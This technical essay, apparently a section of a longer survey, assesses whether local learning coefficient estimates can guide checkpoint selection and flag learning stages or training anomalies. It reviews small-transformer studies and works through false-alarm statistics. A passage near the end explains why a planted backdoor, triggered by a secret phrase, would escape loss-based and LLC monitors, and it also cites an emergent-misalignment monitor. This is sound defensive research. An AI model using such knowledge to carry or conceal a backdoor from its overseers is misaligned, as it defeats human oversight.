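A common stopping rule ends the run when validation loss hasn't improved for a set number of checks. On a grokking task, this rule would stop too soon, but an LLC estimate that mirrors the validation loss would probably lead to the same mistake. Two checkpoints with equal validation loss can also differ on the tasks that users care about. Engineers usually deal with this by running those tasks as benchmarks, which takes more work than computing a loss but measures performance on them directly.

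Other signals that need no test data could also help in choosing a checkpoint or deciding when to stop. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. They measured how similar these routes are for different examples, and how consistent each example's route is from layer to layer. Both measures tracked performance on downstream tasks during pretraining and required almost no extra computation. They only work for mixture-of-experts models, but many large models use this design.

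Evidence from Pythia-1B is discouraging for using these estimates to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. Ji and colleagues compared SGLD estimates for the model's components with a probe related to the distance back to the opening bracket. The typical correlation was 0.75 over the whole of training but only 0.05 for changes from one checkpoint to the next. An estimate that follows only the long-term trend can't pick the best of the last ten checkpoints. Better sampling might give better results, since these chains moved far from the checkpoint.

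A fair test on small models would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train several dozen networks, choose one checkpoint from each run by validation loss and another by a rule that also uses the LLC estimate, and score both on data that neither rule had used. For early stopping, they could estimate the LLC a fifth of the way through each run and check whether adding it to the loss curve improves a forecast of the final result. They would have to fix the rule and the sampler settings before looking at the scores, because there are enough settings to make almost any rule look good afterwards.

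A rule that passed would also help companies build more capable models for less money. Murfet told Filan that research on the theory seems fairly low-risk if AI can become dangerous without deeper theoretical insight. But he said researchers would have to reconsider if progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

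## Detecting learning stages and anomalies during a run

The LLC estimate is useful for alerts only if it moves when something important changes inside the network and stays fairly steady otherwise. Researchers have mostly studied whether it responds to such changes, using transformers with at most a few million parameters, and have paid less attention to how often it gives false alarms.

### Learning stages in two small transformers

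In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper quoted above, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems. For each problem, it received several input-output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network picks up the rule from its input without changing its weights.

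They treated any point where the LLC curve levelled off as a boundary between stages. To find these points, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked where the slope was zero or nearly zero. This gave five stages in each run. They then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal workings, and found some in the first four stages of both runs.

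| Network | Training steps | What changed | Is the boundary at the end clear in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which | No |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common short sequences and began to use token positions | No |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Developed heads that attend to the previous token | No |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Developed induction heads, and in-context learning improved | No |
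| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples | Yes |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples | Yes |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Became worse on unusually large inputs | No |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Became worse still on those inputs | No |

The language model provides the best evidence that the LLC estimate can give an early warning. Its estimate began to fall at about step 6,500, but its induction heads formed only after step 8,500. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The loss curve doesn't clearly show a change at either step. The same four stages appeared in all five runs with different training seeds. However, the heads that would make up the induction circuit had already started working together before step 6,500, so the estimate began to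 fall after the circuit had begun to form.

The later stages of the regression model are the closest thing to an anomaly in these experiments. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on much larger ones, while its LLC estimate fell sharply. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall. The loss curve showed when this period began, but not what was going wrong.

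They also tracked curvature in the regression model. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four boundaries, and both fell from about step 20,000 while the LLC estimate was still rising. This is better evidence than the Pythia-1B results that the estimate contains information beyond curvature. But even for a purely quadratic loss, a soft count of constrained directions can rise while the trace falls. The comparison didn't include such a count, which is computed from the full spread of curvatures and might show the same boundaries as the LLC.

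### Boundaries found in hindsight

Hoogland and colleagues found all of these boundaries after training had finished. Their smoothing used the whole curve, including estimates from after each boundary, and an observer can recognize a plateau only after the curve has left it. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the language model's stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500 would contain only two checkpoints, so an engineer would barely have time to confirm that the estimate was falling before the stage ended.

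The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a nearly flat slope, and whether the slope is measured against the training step or its logarithm. A team could fix these settings in advance so that the procedure runs without human judgment, but it would still need estimates from later checkpoints.

Another weakness is that they looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. The stages are long, and a network early in training is always learning something, so it would be easy to find some matches for almost any division. Comparing the boundaries with randomly placed ones would have been a stricter test.

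Stages are harder to identify late in training. In three of the five language runs, the last stage seemed to divide further, but Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from this because the late estimates are noisy. This noise is discouraging for large runs, which use most of their compute long after the first rapid changes. *Math for AI safety* calls the validation of this kind of tracking preliminary and notes that it has mostly involved relatively small networks.

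Theory also doesn't determine whether a monitor should watch for rises or falls in the LLC. In the standard argument about Bayesian learning, learning moves to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends this argument to agents that learn from rewards, predicting that simple policies with poor results give way to complex policies with better ones. The falls in the LLC of both small transformers don't fit this pattern, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining them is an open problem. An alarm would therefore have to respond to both rises and falls.

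### A network that turns to memorization

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a change that an engineer might well want to catch. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on similar regression problems, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list. A network can solve these problems with ridge regression, which works for any linear rule. It can also memorize the list and work out which entry fits the examples. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training problems but fails on new rules.

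With very short lists, the networks went straight to memorizing. With lists of 16 to 128 rules, they first approached the general solution and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. With 362 rules or more, they stayed with the general solution until the end of training.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity described earlier, which favours the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later in training. To check this, they estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. The estimates for memorizing networks rose with the length of the list, and exceeded those for the general solution at about the length where networks began to pass through the general solution before memorizing. This fits the explanation, although the estimates unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules.

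Carroll and colleagues timed the change by the point where the loss on new rules was lowest, which takes much less compute to find than the LLC. Their LLC estimates didn't detect the change as it happened. The results also suggest that memorization is harder to detect with the LLC, because the direction of the effect depends on how much is memorized. Memorizing a long list gives a higher LLC than the general solution, in line with the grokking results, but memorizing a short list gives a lower one. A model that overfits to a few repeated documents could therefore lower the estimate.

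### Locating a change

An estimate for the whole model doesn't show which part of it changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with two refinements, tested on the same type of small language model.

For the weight-refined LLC, the sampler moves only chosen weights, such as those of one attention head, and keeps the rest at their checkpoint values. For the data-refined LLC, it moves the weights as usual but takes its gradients and losses from a different dataset. A researcher can also combine the two, for example to measure how tightly a dataset of computer code constrains one head.

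Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of every attention head throughout training and used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the types of head they had separately identified by behaviour. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more word sequences tended to have higher estimates, while heads that carried out simple procedures, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones.

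Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues switched off each head in turn and found that the one with the higher code estimate mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

They then used text generated by a one-layer model, so that it contained only simple word patterns. On this text, the estimates for some first-layer heads began to fall during the third stage, just before the induction heads formed. This suggested that the heads were losing simple patterns and starting to support the second layer. Experiments that altered the signals between heads confirmed that the two layers had begun to work together, for example on nested brackets.

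This is the most convincing evidence that LLC curves can help researchers find real structure, since independent methods confirmed what the curves suggested. But the evidence comes from hindsight. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads with confidence without seeing how the curves developed over training. They also can't guarantee that the values are accurate, though they have reason to believe the order of the heads is right. Data refinement also has the slope problem described earlier, because the network wasn't trained to minimize the loss on code alone.

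### Evidence against using the estimate as an alarm

A researcher posting on a forum in 2026 tested whether the LLC estimate changes when a network forms a circuit. The networks were toy models that compress several features into two hidden dimensions, like the polygon networks described earlier. The researcher focused on a late jump in the weight matrix's effective rank, which measures how many directions the matrix uses, from about 1.81 to 2.

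Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings and different seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But its response coincided with a late change in rank, whereas the features had appeared much earlier, at around step 700. A monitor based on the estimate would have detected the new structure long after it formed.

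The researcher also trained networks on less sparse data, where the network keeps just two features and the transition never happens. The estimate drifted about three times as much there as in the standard setting, though it should have drifted less if it responded mainly to transitions. These are tiny networks, and other sampler settings might give a different result. Still, an alarm can't be calibrated without this kind of comparison, which shows how much the estimate moves when there is no transition to detect. The stage studies don't include one.

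The bracket-distance probe that Ji and colleagues used provides evidence from a much larger model, Pythia-1B. The probe is a linear readout of the model's early activations, and it becomes more accurate as the model acquires the bracket-distance feature. The table gives the typical correlation between the probe's accuracy and several measurements of each component across the 154 checkpoints.

| Measurement | Whole run | After removing a steady trend | Between adjacent checkpoints |
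|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD estimate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher information | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gradient size | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of switching the component off | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Loss on closing brackets | −0.37 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

Over the whole run, the SGLD estimate tracked the feature far better than any other measurement, even with a steady trend removed. That makes it useful for studying a finished run. An alert, however, depends on changes between adjacent checkpoints, and the correlation between those changes was close to zero.

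The figure of 0.05 doesn't prove that a properly local LLC estimate would fail. None of the other measurements tracked the feature from one checkpoint to the next either, which suggests that short-term changes in the readout's accuracy were partly noise. But some changes between adjacent checkpoints are clearly measurable. When Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output by a few percent and measured the effect on predictions, changes in that effect had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of switching the component off. The high correlation is unsurprising because the two interventions are similar, but the scaling measurement takes only a few forward passes per component.

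### How often an alarm would go off by chance

The simplest alarm would compare each estimate with the value expected from earlier checkpoints and go off if the gap exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the engineer needs to know how much the estimate varies by chance.

With a million data points, nβ is 72,400 at the standard temperature. The loss on a minibatch differs from the loss on the full dataset because some minibatches happen to be harder than others. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and the sampler records 400 independent draws, the standard error of the estimate is

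72,400 × 0.05 / √400 ≈ 180

A Gaussian error exceeds two standard errors in either direction about 4.6 percent of the time, and three standard errors about 0.27 percent of the time. Over Pythia's 154 checkpoints, a threshold of two standard errors would therefore cause about 7 false alarms, and a threshold of three would cause about 0.4. These counts assume that the errors are independent and Gaussian, and that the engineer's expected value is exactly right.

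Taking more measurements produces more false alarms. With a three-sigma threshold, an estimate every 100 steps of Pythia's 143,000-step run would give about 4 false alarms, and measuring all 144 components of Pythia-1B at every checkpoint would give about 60. Reducing the expected number from 60 to 0.4 would require raising the threshold to about 4.3 sigma.

A high threshold also misses real changes. If the alarm compares adjacent checkpoints, both estimates contribute error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one estimate (about 180), or about 256. This puts the three-sigma threshold at about 770. A true change of that size would set off the alarm only half the time, and a change of 100 would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 100 without more false alarms would take about 23,600 independent draws per estimate, 59 times the current number.

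Sampling at a lower nβ removes most of this noise. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 22 for their language model. At that setting, the same minibatch noise over 400 draws would cause an error of only about 0.06, and the natural spread of losses along the chain matters more. In the volume-law argument used earlier, nβ times the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with variance λ. With 400 independent draws and a coefficient of 100, the standard error is √(100/400), or 0.5. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, between estimates with different sampler seeds.

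Their curves are therefore much less noisy than the calculation at the standard temperature implies. But a low nβ also lets the chains reach parameter settings with much higher loss, which makes the estimate less local, so an engineer may have to choose between precision and locality.

Real errors are also less regular than Gaussian ones. Successive draws are correlated, so 400 steps yield fewer than 400 independent draws of the parameters. A single diverging chain can produce an error of hundreds of standard errors. Even a perfect estimate changes during a healthy run, especially early on, so the threshold has to allow for normal drift, which engineers can measure only in comparable healthy runs.

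### Shared minibatches and random seeds

Much of the noise cancels when comparing checkpoints if the sampler uses the same minibatches in the same order at every checkpoint. A minibatch full of difficult text then raises the sampled loss at every checkpoint and hardly affects the differences between them. Reusing the random seed for the injected noise helps in the same way, because each chain then receives the same sequence of random pushes at every checkpoint.

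If each estimate has standard error s, and the errors at the two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

The table applies this to an s of 180.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the difference | Three-sigma threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate minibatches and seeds) | 256 | 768 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 243 |
| 0.99 | 26 | 77 |

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before sampling each checkpoint. This made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, though the difference was noticeable mainly late in training. They don't report the correlation between errors at different checkpoints. An engineer would need it to set a threshold, and could measure it by sampling two checkpoints with several shared seeds and seeing how closely their errors move together.

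A shared seed doesn't make each estimate more accurate, though. If the minibatches are unrepresentative, every point on the curve has a similar error, and the smooth curve looks more accurate than it is. The cancellation also weakens as the network changes, because a minibatch that was hard for one checkpoint may not be equally hard for a later one. The noise could therefore grow while the network is going through a real change.

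An engineer can confirm an alarm by requiring two successive estimates beyond two sigma on the same side. If the errors are independent, this rule would give only about 0.16 false alarms on average over Pythia's checkpoints, though it delays each alarm by one checkpoint. But the same fluke can appear in both estimates if they share seeds, so the second estimate should use new ones.

### Which anomalies it could catch

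In 2023, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, part of the first work on the estimator, listed anomaly detection as a potential application of LLC estimation. How promising this application is depends heavily on the kind of anomaly.

The LLC is of little use for loss spikes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that monitors the loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and other training metrics, and runs real-time checks that add no work for the GPUs. If the loss becomes an invalid number without a clear cause, the system suspends training and runs diagnostic tests. An LLC estimate would arrive later than these checks, and it might be negative, because a network in the middle of a spike is far from a minimum. The LLC could perhaps help after a spike, by showing whether a network whose loss has recovered also tolerates changes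 in its weights as well as it did before, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Corrupted training data is harder to detect. If the bad text is gibberish, the training loss on it is high and an ordinary alarm should go off. If it consists of repeated documents, the training loss falls, and the held-out loss has to show the problem, as it did in Wang's experiments with eight repeated examples. An LLC estimate on fixed, clean data would respond only after the network had changed.

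Deliberate poisoning may escape both kinds of monitor. Suppose a few documents teach a model to misbehave after a secret phrase. Ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so the misbehaviour has almost no effect on the average loss on that text, either at the checkpoint or at nearby parameter settings. The LLC on ordinary text would therefore barely depend on the misbehaviour. Sampling on text that contains the phrase might reveal the problem, but an engineer who knew the phrase could test the model on it directly.

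Memorization is a more plausible target because it constrains parameters, and the heads with more memorized sequences did have higher estimates. But the estimate can't distinguish unwanted memorization from learning common phrases, which is a normal part of training a language model. Carroll and colleagues' short lists also show that memorization can go with a lower estimate instead. Comparing the loss on training documents with the loss on similar unseen ones tests for memorization directly.

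Detecting new capabilities is the most important case for safety and the one where the LLC has an advantage in principle. Researchers have to choose in advance which capability a benchmark will test. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the LLC can reveal a change without such knowledge, though researchers then have to work out what changed. They expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. A dangerous skill that matters for one passage in 100,000 would have little effect on an average over all text. Data refinement could make the estimate more sensitive to that skill, but engineers would already need to know which text to use, and they could then test the skill directly.

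### Tests with planted faults

The best way to test monitors is to cause a fault deliberately and see which one responds first. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, did this with monitors other than the local learning coefficient. Their model had 8 billion parameters, with 1 billion active for each token. They reduced the numerical precision of one step in FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention. This introduces small errors that push the weights in consistent directions.

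Over n samples, the consistent part of these errors grows in proportion to n, while the random part grows only like √n. With 100 times as many samples, the consistent part is therefore ten times larger relative to the random part. Huang and colleagues look for the consistent part in how the attention weights change over a window of recent steps, where it concentrates the change in a few directions. In one run, this signal departed from the healthy baseline about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient norm were both still falling.

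So a monitor of a network's internals can warn of a problem much earlier than the usual signals. But Huang and colleagues designed their monitor around a known fault, and it measures the weight changes directly. They note that damage to large networks can go unnoticed when it lies in directions that currently have little effect on the output. The LLC estimate might miss such damage too, because the sampler measures changes in loss.

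None of the LLC studies discussed here planted faults in a run and measured how often the estimate detected them, and nobody seems to have published such a test. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulates thousands of permanent hardware faults during language-model training and measures how well detectors for invalid numbers work. To run one for the LLC, researchers could save checkpoints from runs like these and compare the estimate with the loss, the gradient norm and simple tests of rounding or noise.

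LLC studies should report how often an alarm misses problems and how often it goes off falsely, but they have not yet done so. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a different alarm, designed for models that begin to behave dangerously in general after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The monitor tracks how far a model's internal activations drift along seven fixed directions related to alignment. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, it missed 1.8 percent of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the others. Even that false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms over 154 checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues add that the monitor may need recalibration to work reliably under new training conditions.

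### A failed sampler or a changed model

A sampler failure may trigger an LLC alarm even when the model is fine, as may have happened with the smallest Pythia model at step 90,000. The loss traces are the first thing to check.

If the traces look normal, the engineer can rerun the sampler on the suspicious checkpoint and the one before it, with new minibatches and random seeds. If the difference disappears, it was probably noise. If it remains, the engineer can halve the step size and double the number of steps to test whether the difference comes from the sampler's finite step size. The values of nβ and γ should stay the same.

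If every chain suddenly diverges at one checkpoint, the loss may have become unusually steep in some directions, so a monitor should report the failure rather than silently discard it. Measuring the largest curvature directly, or adding a fixed amount of noise to the weights and recording the loss, would help check this explanation without SGLD.

Even if a change in the estimate is repeatable, an engineer can't tell from it whether the change in the model is harmful. To find out, they would have to check held-out losses, benchmarks and individual components while the run continued or sat idle. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, repeating the estimates for two checkpoints would take about 7 hours on a single H200, before any of these checks began.
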